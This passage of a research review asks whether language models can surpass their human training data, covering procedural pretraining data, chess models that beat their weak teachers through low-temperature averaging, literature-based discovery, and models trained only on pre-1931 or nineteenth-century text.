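Changing this setting helped the ordinary model more than the automata had, and the automata then added no measurable benefit. One possible explanation is that large embeddings make early training on text difficult, and that the automaton stage, which used equally large ones, had already adapted the rest of the network to them. Lee's team had found almost no benefit from other ways of setting the starting weights, but they had concentrated on the weights inside the network. Stern's team did not search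 again for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so a different amount might still help. The result gives some support to the learner hypothesis, because a change of method lowered the loss more than the additional data had.

A further set of experiments gave each approach its best starting weights. Adding a procedural stage to the usual training, with either brackets or automata, lowered the loss of models then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of human text. By 1 billion tokens, the difference was within the normal variation between runs. The advantage with small amounts of human text is therefore probably real, but a model soon learns the same things from the text.

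Procedural data did worse in comparisons that held total computation fixed, so that training on it left less computation for training on human text.

- With only 100 million tokens of human text, spending 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the budget on brackets, automata or a new look-up task increased the loss. Further passes over the same text were a better use of the computation.
- With plentiful text, no procedural source did significantly better than text alone at any of three computing budgets, even though the researchers looked for the best model size for each.
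- An 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens did no better, either in loss or on a suite of 22 tests, when half a billion of those tokens were brackets or automata.

The test with scarce text was a mild one. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the budget of 10¹⁸ operations was enough for a 561-million-parameter model to read about 300 million tokens, or the same text three times. Repeating text so few times is nearly as good as having fresh text. Procedural data might compare better with a twentieth pass than with a third, and developers who had to repeat text that often would have more reason to use it.

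Stern's team also found that models began to forget the first stage as soon as training switched to human text, getting worse at predicting automata and brackets. This might be harmless if they keep the habit of looking back and lose only their familiarity with particular symbols. But the same thing happened after a first stage on computer code, even though most of its tokens also occur in ordinary text. Mixing a little procedural data into every batch prevented the forgetting but did not significantly lower the loss on human text, so forgetting is unlikely to be the only reason for the disappointing results.

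### Larger models and the state of the dispute

The best evidence for procedural data comes from larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and averaged their scores on ten tests. A 3-billion-parameter model trained first on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of a mostly web-based mixture. Without brackets, it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Training on brackets used about 1 per cent of the computation and reduced the tokens needed by at least 21 billion. In longer runs, the average gain was 1.0 to 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.6 at 7 billion, and it was positive in all 14 measurements.

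Hu's group had thought that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar, because brackets nest as phrases do. Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign of this. Of 12 models, each a different combination of size and text, only one showed a stable improvement in telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. All 12 got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, and the improvement was stable in seven. Automata, which have no grammar, helped about as much as brackets. But training on removing duplicates, an exercise that had helped Jiang's smaller models, lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi's team suggests that this exercise requires a model to remember only whether a token has appeared, not where.

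These results don't directly contradict Stern's, because Yamaguchi's team measured test scores rather than loss, and its largest models were about eight times the size of Stern's largest. But the team did not vary the starting weights, the change that had closed the gap in Stern's experiment, and it ran most configurations only once. In another replication, *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tried brackets with several model sizes, tokenizers and languages. They reproduced the original gain, but it did not appear consistently in other setups, and some runs in English, Czech and Finnish came out worse than training without brackets.

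The best-supported conclusion is that procedural data can teach a model to look things up in its own context, which helps when there is very little text. A gain of about one point in larger models may also be real, but it needs to be tested with better starting weights. The results give no reason to think that large amounts of procedural data could replace ordinary text. They count against the provenance hypothesis when models are judged by their loss on human text, and less strongly when they are judged by standard tests. But both measures favour human text, because the models have to predict it or answer questions about it. Neither shows whether other data would help a model discover something new.

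### Sequences from nature

Data that no human wrote can also come from nature, as protein and DNA sequences do. Researchers are using such data to build foundation models for protein folding, gene regulation and chemistry. Foundation models learn from a large body of data before being adapted to particular tasks. Biologists want predictions about molecules that nobody has studied, and non-human data suits this task better than predicting English because the data and the task concern the same thing.

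There is much less reason to expect protein sequences to improve a language model. In the experiment by Veitsman and colleagues, training on proteins helped only about as much as training on random numbers. Each of the 20 standard amino acids was a token, and the network's weights barely changed during training on them. The researchers concluded that this kind of network can't easily learn the structure in proteins, at least with such simple tokens.

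Peter Chang, a researcher at MIT, says in the university's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that the hope behind scientific foundation models is that a model trained to make predictions will also learn about the field, and that people can then use this knowledge for other tasks. He and his co-authors tested this with planets, where the underlying law is known.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

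Johannes Kepler found geometric rules that predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained those rules with a law of gravitation that also applies to cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns something like Newton's law.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's equations and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values and joined the positions into sequences totalling 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

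The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law should need only a few examples. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others poorly. The team also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which ignores both distance and the mass of the sun. When the researchers applied the same search to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

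Neither the amount nor the source of the data explains this failure well. The positions came from exact equations, without human errors or opinions, and there were enough of them for almost perfect predictions. That leaves the learner hypothesis. A model trained to predict the next token needs to learn only enough to do that task, and Kepler's geometry is enough to predict orbits.

The data may still be partly responsible. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's rules were enough to describe all the motion in it. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the coordinates may not have contained everything the model needed to predict the force. More varied simulations, with colliding or falling objects, might have led the same model to a more general law.

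Vafa and colleagues also ran simpler tests that avoid this problem. In one, something moves left, moves right or stays still on a row of five positions, and a network reads only the moves. The moves fully determine the position, and every type of network learned to predict legal moves without error. The researchers then gave the networks new tasks in which the answer depended only on the position. A network that keeps track of position should treat two sequences alike if they end in the same place. On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 is perfect, an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 on this, and a transformer scored 0.48. Both had the same training data, so the difference came from the type of network.

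When researchers had networks trained on the board game Othello reconstruct the full board, the networks often got it wrong but still got the legal next moves right. They had recovered only as much of the board as they needed for the task they were trained on.

Changing the learner can help with gravitation too. Vafa's team cites a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues used a different kind of network to recover the law of gravitation from orbital data. But they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, which supplied a good part of the answer. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the reason for the transformer's failure as still unclear.

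### How far this is from a model with no human text

Lee and colleagues would eventually like to do all pretraining on synthetic data and then use a small, carefully chosen set of human texts to teach the model what words mean. In their main experiments, however, data from automata made up at most about 4 per cent of the training tokens. Jiang's exercises helped when they made up 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Stern's team used at most a tenth of the computation for procedural data in its matched comparisons.

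Lee's team also took a model trained only on automata and tested it on English, replacing each English token with one from the automaton vocabulary. At first, training on automata made the model slightly better at predicting this converted text, presumably because it had learned how patterns repeat, but the benefit faded with more training. The gain from brackets also seems to depend on ordinary text. It fell from 1.9 points to 0.2 when Yamaguchi and colleagues removed all web pages from the later training and left only code and mathematics.

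A model that people can talk to will always need some human text, because a grid of coloured cells can't show what the word "copper" refers to. It is less clear how much it needs. In the experiment closest to Lee's plan, a model was trained on brackets and then on 50 million tokens of text. On the suite of 22 tests, where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, it scored 0.032, compared with 0.024 without the brackets.

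## Experiments on whether a model can outperform the people who wrote its data

Researchers can also train a model only on text by people who are weak at some task. The imitation ceiling implies that the model will be no better at the task than the strongest of them. Chess suits this test because websites store huge numbers of games along with the players' ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose.

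### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained a separate transformer with 50 million parameters for each of three rating limits, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each game was a line of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character. Their input never included the board, the rules or anyone's rating.

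Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at settings rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to write a legal move. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. This put the 1000 model 450 to 500 points above the best players in its data, and under the usual rating formula it would score more than 90 per cent against them. The 1500 model did not outperform the players in its data.

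The two successful models beat their players only at low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a program chooses among the options a model has predicted. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of option i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities as the model learned them. Lower temperatures favour the more likely options, and close to zero the program always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues tried settings from 0.001 to 1.5. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network, so the same model, with the same training data, could play below or above the level of its best teachers.

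### Which mistakes averaging removes

Suppose in some position, the players in the training data choose the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of five different mistakes 12 per cent of the time. A model that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each probability, which gives 0.16 for the best move and 0.0144 for each mistake, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The model therefore plays the best move 0.16 / (0.16 + 5 × 0.0144), or 69 per cent, of the time.

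In another position, half the players make the same mistake. Only 30 per cent find the best move, and two other mistakes account for 10 per cent each.

| Chance of playing the best move (per cent) | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Likeliest move only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players make different mistakes | 40 | 69 | 100 |
| Half the players make the same mistake | 30 | 25 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the authors. It removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but makes a mistake more frequent if more people make it than get the answer right. More games by the same kind of player would not help with the trap, because the model would only learn the figures of 50 and 30 per cent more precisely. Games by players who know the trap would help, as would a program that works out what happens next. The mildest version of the provenance hypothesis is therefore correct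 for mistakes that most authors share, at least if the model only takes a vote.

Zhang and colleagues proved several general results about this. Because the model with the lowest possible loss reproduces its authors' average habits, its expected score at temperature 1 is the average of their scores,

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k,

and an average can't exceed the highest of the numbers that go into it. Lowering the temperature far enough beats the best author if, and only if, always taking the likeliest option does. One author can be enough. If a player knows the best move but sometimes moves at random, the best move is still the likeliest, and the model can play as that player would without the lapses.

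The remaining case involves authors who are good at different things. Suppose each of five players knows the best move in a different fifth of all positions and otherwise picks at random from ten moves. Each player then finds the best move 28 per cent of the time. In any position, the best move gets an average probability of (1 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.28 and every other move gets 0.08. A model that learns these averages and always picks the most likely move is therefore right every time. This depends on the four players who don't know the answer guessing at random. If they all made the same mistake, the model would choose that move instead.

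Real chess models gain much less than this. The researchers took 100 games played by the 1000 model and compared the moves it made at a temperature of 0.001 with those it would have made at 1. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent on average, and the share of moves that Stockfish rated best from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Most positions changed little, but in some the chance of winning rose by more than 5 percentage points. That fits the idea that averaging mainly prevents occasional blunders.

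### Why the 1500 model did not improve

*Transcendence* attributes this to a lack of diversity. For positions that had occurred more than a hundred times, the researchers measured how evenly the players' choices were spread over the legal moves. Choices varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among those rated up to 1500. The researchers think a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Players at 1500 more often have the same gaps in their knowledge, which averaging can't fill.

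The evidence for this is weak. Few positions from the middle of a game occur a hundred times, so the measurement covers mostly openings and endgames. It also counts any disagreement as diversity, including disagreement between two equally good moves. And the results would look the same if the limit were in the network, because one with 50 million parameters and no view of the board couldn't play much better than a rating of 1500. Training a larger network on the same games would help tell the two explanations apart.

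Two smaller experiments support the role of averaging itself. In one, five simulated experts each used a slightly wrong version of the correct rule to sort points into ten classes. A simple model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the experts differed enough and the temperature was low. In the other, lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but the experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

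Developers often use voting more directly, by having a model answer the same question many times and keeping the most common answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that this method has the same weakness. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one approaches 100 per cent if the model is more likely to give the right answer, and zero if it is more likely to give the wrong one.

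*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studies rules for overturning the majority vote among a model's answers. In its example, a model answers a competition problem 16 times, and its most common answer is 9. The same model then writes eight programs to solve the problem, and seven of them return 83. The rule requires at least six programs to agree, so 83 replaces 9. Running a program adds a calculation that the model did not do itself, but a program based on the same misreading of the question will repeat the mistake.

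Zhang and colleagues write that their chess result is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not. At low temperature, the model plays only moves that the players it learned from were already likely to play, whereas Go programs that learned from winning and losing have played some moves that human players were unlikely to choose. The result refutes the imitation ceiling as a claim about individual authors, but it leaves open whether a model can produce knowledge that none of them had.

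### Choosing and combining experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways besides averaging for a model to surpass the people who wrote its data. It can rely on whichever person knows the subject, or it can combine facts that different people know. To test all three, the researchers built a fictional world by taking a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and changing the names so that no model could have read the answers before. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about this world, and the researchers fine-tuned language models on those paragraphs.

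In the averaging experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had a false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20 per cent of the facts, GPT-2 answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always chose the most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

Relying on the right author matters when most people are wrong in the same way. Suppose 50 lawyers understand a point of law and 950 other people share a misconception about it. If everyone writes one page, 95 per cent of the pages are wrong. But if each lawyer writes 40 pages and only one in ten of the others writes a page, there are 2,000 correct pages and 95 wrong ones. A model trained on these pages will usually be right even at temperature 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem about averages, which assumes that every author is equally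 likely to have written about any given question. Abreu and colleagues proved that a model can outperform each of two authors in this way only if, on the whole, the author who is better at a question also writes more about it.

In the experiment, each expert knew just 1 or 10 per cent of all facts, concentrated in particular areas. GPT-2 became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. On the internet, however, people write a great deal about things they don't understand. The experts' false beliefs again seem to have been random, so the experiment did not directly test a misconception that most people share.

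Combining facts was much harder. One expert might know a person's home town, and another might know which river runs through that town, while nobody knows which river runs through the person's home town. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples of combined facts that one expert knew. They then asked it about combinations that no expert knew.

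| Method | Correct answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Guessing from which names often occur together | 20 |
| Ordinary training | 34 |
| Single facts reworded in several ways | 37 |
| Model names the intermediate fact first | over 60 |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so missing information can't explain the low scores. Letting it write out the intermediate step helped far more than rewording the text, and in preliminary tests larger models did only slightly better. These results favour the learner hypothesis for this limit. As its authors acknowledge, the taxonomy does not cover the discovery of a skill that no expert had even in part.

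### A treatment hidden in two sets of articles

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson showed that real scientific literature contains unnoticed combinations of this kind. He was looking at Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later tool for such searches, describes his steps:

1. Articles on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and that their red blood cells were too stiff.
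2. Articles that did not mention Raynaud's reported that fish oil in the diet made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had yet proposed in print.

Swanson's argument drew on 34 articles about the blood changes and Raynaud's and 25 about fish oil, and the two groups did not cite each other. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* says that he went through the titles by hand. He therefore reached the idea without a language model, but it shows that a body of human text can imply something none of its authors knew.

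*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) tested the idea on 32 patients, who took fish oil or olive oil capsules. In the fish-oil group, the median time in the cold before an attack rose from 31 to 47 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with no underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson's prediction was partly right, although the trial was small.

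One success does not show how easy such ideas are to find. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, used a program to search 12.9 million medical records and link any two terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. This gave 10.9 million links among about 113,000 terms. Some terms, such as "blood", are linked to nearly everything, so almost any two terms share a link to a third. The hard part is telling which of these indirect connections matter.

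When Wren's program ranked terms by how many links they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. A more refined ranking, which gave more weight to terms that appear together more often than expected by chance, put it 1,512th. Both lists included connections that were already known, so fish oil's rank among new ideas would have been somewhat higher, but a researcher working down either list would still have had to consider many other suggestions first. Wren found only five papers that mentioned both Raynaud's and fish oil. Three were about searching the literature, one was the 1989 trial, and one found no significant benefit for patients with a related disease.

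### Predicting useful materials from word patterns

A better ranking can make the search practical. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) looked for thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. They collected 3.3 million scientific abstracts, kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials, and trained a small network on those to predict the words near each word. Training gave each word an embedding, a list of 200 numbers, and words used in similar contexts got similar embeddings. They then ranked materials by how closely their embeddings matched that of "thermoelectric", leaving out any that had appeared in an abstract with that word or a related one.

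For example, the name of one high-ranking compound, CsAgGa₂Se₄, tended to appear near "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic". Many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides, nearly all have a band gap, and many have optical uses, but no abstract had put these facts together for that compound.

To test the method, the researchers trained it on abstracts from before each of 18 cut-off years and checked which materials scientists studied next. Materials in its top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, which is a fairer comparison because a chemist would rule out most materials without one. When trained on abstracts from before 2009, the method ranked CuGaTe₂ in its top five, four years before a paper reported that it was one of the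 best thermoelectrics known.

For materials with no thermoelectric research in the abstracts, the researchers also compared the rankings with physical calculations that the network had never seen. The ten highest-ranked of these materials had an average computed power factor, one component of how well a thermoelectric performs, 3.6 times the average for such candidates and 2.4 times the average for known thermoelectrics. This is good evidence that the word patterns reflected the materials themselves and not just what chemists would choose to study. Individual rankings are less certain, because *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design* (Radaković, Batalović and Novaković, 2026) points out that embeddings can vary with the mix of text they are trained on.

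More text helped only if it was relevant, so for this task the data-quantity hypothesis holds for papers about materials but not for human text in general. Predictions improved as abstracts from more recent years were added. But removing more than half of the abstracts because they were off the subject also improved results, and training on all of Wikipedia, with about ten times as much text, gave much worse results on analogies from materials science.

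### Inferring a fact that no document contains

Tshitoyan's team told the program what to look for. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can combine scattered evidence during training without being told to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between a city with a code name, such as "City 50337", and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle, and three are normally enough to locate it, but each training example gave only one.

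The researchers afterwards asked the models what City 50337 was, with none of the distances in the prompt. On average over five hidden cities, the models named the correct city 56 per cent of the time. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57 per cent when the other options came from neighbouring countries. The models could not write out any reasoning before answering. They did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them, which suggests that the trained models had worked out the location during training.

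Other tasks showed how much evidence the models could combine. To be 90 per cent confident whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time takes at least 122 tosses. The models saw each toss as a separate example, and in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could tell from the models' answers which coin they had trained on. Models trained only on single inputs and outputs of a hidden function could often write down simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models usually failed to identify the pair, though they did better than chance.

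This is weaker than a scientific discovery, because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to connect it with a new name. The researchers also used data sets that contained little besides the relevant evidence, whereas in ordinary pretraining clues to an unknown fact would be rare and mixed with everything else. They described the ability as unreliable. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, so these 2024 results probably understate what current models can do.

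*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reviews related experiments in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training text agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the rest. A model might therefore reject a widely shared mistake if it conflicts with enough of its other training text, which a simple vote among authors could never do.

### Predicting the results of experiments

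*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared models directly with specialists. Its test, BrainBench, pairs each of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which a neuroscientist changed the result but kept the abstract coherent. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that typical changes in a similar set of cases, produced by GPT-4, were swapping the roles of brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". People chose the version they thought was real, and the researchers counted a model as choosing the version to which it assigned lower perplexity.

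| Who chose | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 |
| 171 neuroscience experts | 63.4 |
| Only the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable on the item | 66.2 |
| Language models, on average | 81.4 |

Base models did better than versions trained to hold conversations, so this ability came from learning to predict text, not from reinforcement learning. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Further training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers improved one of the 7-billion-parameter models. This supports the data-quantity hypothesis for this task, though the added text was again relevant to the task.

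Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts, and the models did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in advance, than on later ones. With only the altered sentences, and not the background and methods, the models did much worse. They were evidently using the description of the experiment to judge its result, not just spotting the altered sentence by its style.

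How they used it is less clear. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench. A model can therefore succeed on the test without reading a paper as a scientist would, perhaps by using a very large number of statistical associations between methods and results.

The experiment also compares a model that has learned from the work of thousands of scientists with one scientist at a time. If each expert independently had a 63.4 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, a majority vote of eleven experts would be right 82 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the models. Real experts share some mistakes, so a real panel would do worse, but averaging across many scientists could still account for much of the models' lead.

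A study in another field, *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), did compare a model with the combined judgement of experts. Both forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The averaged forecasts of 119 experts correlated at 0.87 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 thus matched a large group of experts without clearly beating them, although their forecasts were already so accurate that there was little room to do better.

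### From choosing a result to proposing one

Picking the true result from two options is much easier than thinking of it. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models summaries of two earlier papers and asked them to write the main idea of a later paper that built on both. This is Swanson's problem without the search, because someone has already picked the two papers that belong together. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real idea, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of two doctoral students (a correlation of 0.76).

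Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 4.75, meaning its ideas were on the right topic but missed the central contribution. Google's far larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. But a good idea can score low, because two papers can lead to many good ideas and only the one that somebody published earns a high score.

The researchers then trained the small model on about 10,000 examples from papers on language processing published before July 2023, and tested it on later papers from eight fields. When trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded similarity to the published idea, it scored 34 per cent higher than Gemini 3 Pro. Supervised fine-tuning on the published ideas was less effective, even with worked reasoning added. Both methods used examples from the same human papers, so the difference came from the method. Some of the gain may reflect bias in the scoring,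 because the model that gave the rewards and the main one that did the final scoring were both versions of Gemini. However, the trained model also came first when Qwen3-14B did the scoring.

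## Tests of discovery beyond the training text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. This is a much harder test than combining two papers that someone has already chosen.

A pass would be good evidence against the strongest version of the provenance hypothesis, because the model would have used human text to reach a theory that none of the writers had. A failure would be harder to interpret, because all three hypotheses predict it. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model reads, people wrote all of it, and today's training methods may make poor use of it.

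*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a date such as 1911 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. The model could avoid mentioning Einstein and still favour the line of reasoning that turned out to be right.

*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested a program on past research. The program looked for disagreements among pre-2021 papers on the atmospheres of distant planets and turned them into ten research questions. Papers from 2021 to 2026 answered two of the questions, partly addressed seven and left one open. But the cut-off applied only to the papers the program searched. The language model that phrased the questions and helped judge their importance had presumably been trained on many of the later papers, which may have influenced the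 results.

### Models trained only on old text

The cleaner approach is to train a model from scratch on old documents. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, the largest such model they knew of. They trained its 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that date because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

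They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same kind of network and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but some of the questions were about things that did not exist in 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from a different mix of subjects and from transcription errors, since software had to read every page from a scan. In a controlled experiment, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training text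 is meant to exclude.

Both models learned from human text, so comparing them shows which human text is more useful, but not whether human text is itself the limit. Testing that would require a third, otherwise identical model trained on something else, and none of the tests here includes one.

Talkie is a better test of whether a model can learn something entirely foreign to its training text. The researchers gave it a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked it to write others. Models trained on old text did far worse than matching models trained on modern text, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. For the best answer, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.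 That suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, but the new concepts came from the examples in the prompt.

### Leaks and blurred cut-offs

If one of these models produced relativity, sceptics would first ask whether the theory had been in its training data. Talkie's filter let some later text through. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get in when a new edition adds a preface or footnotes to an old book, or when a library catalogue has the wrong date.

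A leak may also be hard to notice. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports that talkie, when asked about a second world war, called it unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Anyone who checked for leaks with only that question would have concluded that the model had learned nothing about the war.

Researchers often check a model's cut-off by measuring how surprising descriptions of events from different years are to the model. For Talkie, this measure rose after 1930 in a test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A rise like this does not prove that the cut-off is clean. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) ran similar tests on a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off and found that other models of older text also showed a rise, including one whose training collection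 contained the test work.

The rise for the 1840 model was also gradual, and it began too early. Most of the model's material on that period came from court chronicles that end in 1820, because officials did not compile the next reign's until 1856. A cut-off selects texts by when people wrote them, and people often write about events decades later. The training text for a model with a 1911 cut-off would therefore cover the physics of 1905 to 1911, the years that matter most for the Einstein test, less fully than the date suggests.

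*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) also tests recall directly, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off suggests that later text leaked into the training data. Even a correct answer about an earlier event could come from a leaked modern account of it.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. They estimated they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Their public collection, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, contains the base model, a conversational version and the modern twin. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as a 13-billion-parameter model.

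### Training a nineteenth-century model on physics puzzles

Michael Hla has come closer to the test that Hassabis described. He trained GPT-1900, a small model, on 22 billion tokens of old text and then on old physics texts. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla explains that he next used reinforcement learning to train it on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model had to reason about why that physics failed. This version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later version scored highest.

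Hla also reports in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900. He therefore built a second series of models on a base without that data, and only this series could support a claim of rediscovery.

Even a clean base model would get some help from hindsight, because someone who knows twentieth-century physics picked the observations. In 1900 nobody knew which few puzzles would overturn the theory. Reinforcement learning can add more hindsight if the reward favours answers that resemble the modern explanation. The experiment is a reasonable test of whether a model can explain an anomaly once someone has pointed it out, which is only part of what Einstein did.

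Another of Hla's models, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from about 40 billion tokens. Its training text includes Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but stops before special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion. Llama 3 learned from 375 times as much text. If GPT-1905 failed to find relativity, its small size and the shortage of text would be enough to explain the failure.

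### Making a model forget an algorithm

Training a new model for every historical discovery would be expensive. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make existing models forget one discovery at a time. They chose 20 well-known algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

1. They trained a model to give readable answers that revealed nothing about the chosen algorithm. After this, the models gave nothing away in 90 to 96 per cent of test questions on average.
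2. They gave the model a programming problem with a time limit that it could meet only with an algorithm about as fast as the forgotten one.
3. The model could run programs and revise its solution after feedback. It made 128 attempts without hints, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step description in words.

The table gives the success rates of the largest model, Gemma-4-12B, for five of the algorithms.

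| Algorithm | Purpose | No hint (%) | General hint (%) | Step-by-step hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | Shortest routes in a network | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Euclid | Greatest common divisor | 37.5 | 40.6 | 67.2 |
| Moore's vote | Majority item in a list | 0 | 3.1 | 87.5 |
| Strassen | Faster matrix multiplication | 0 | 0 | 88.3 |
| Hierholzer | Route that uses every link once | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |

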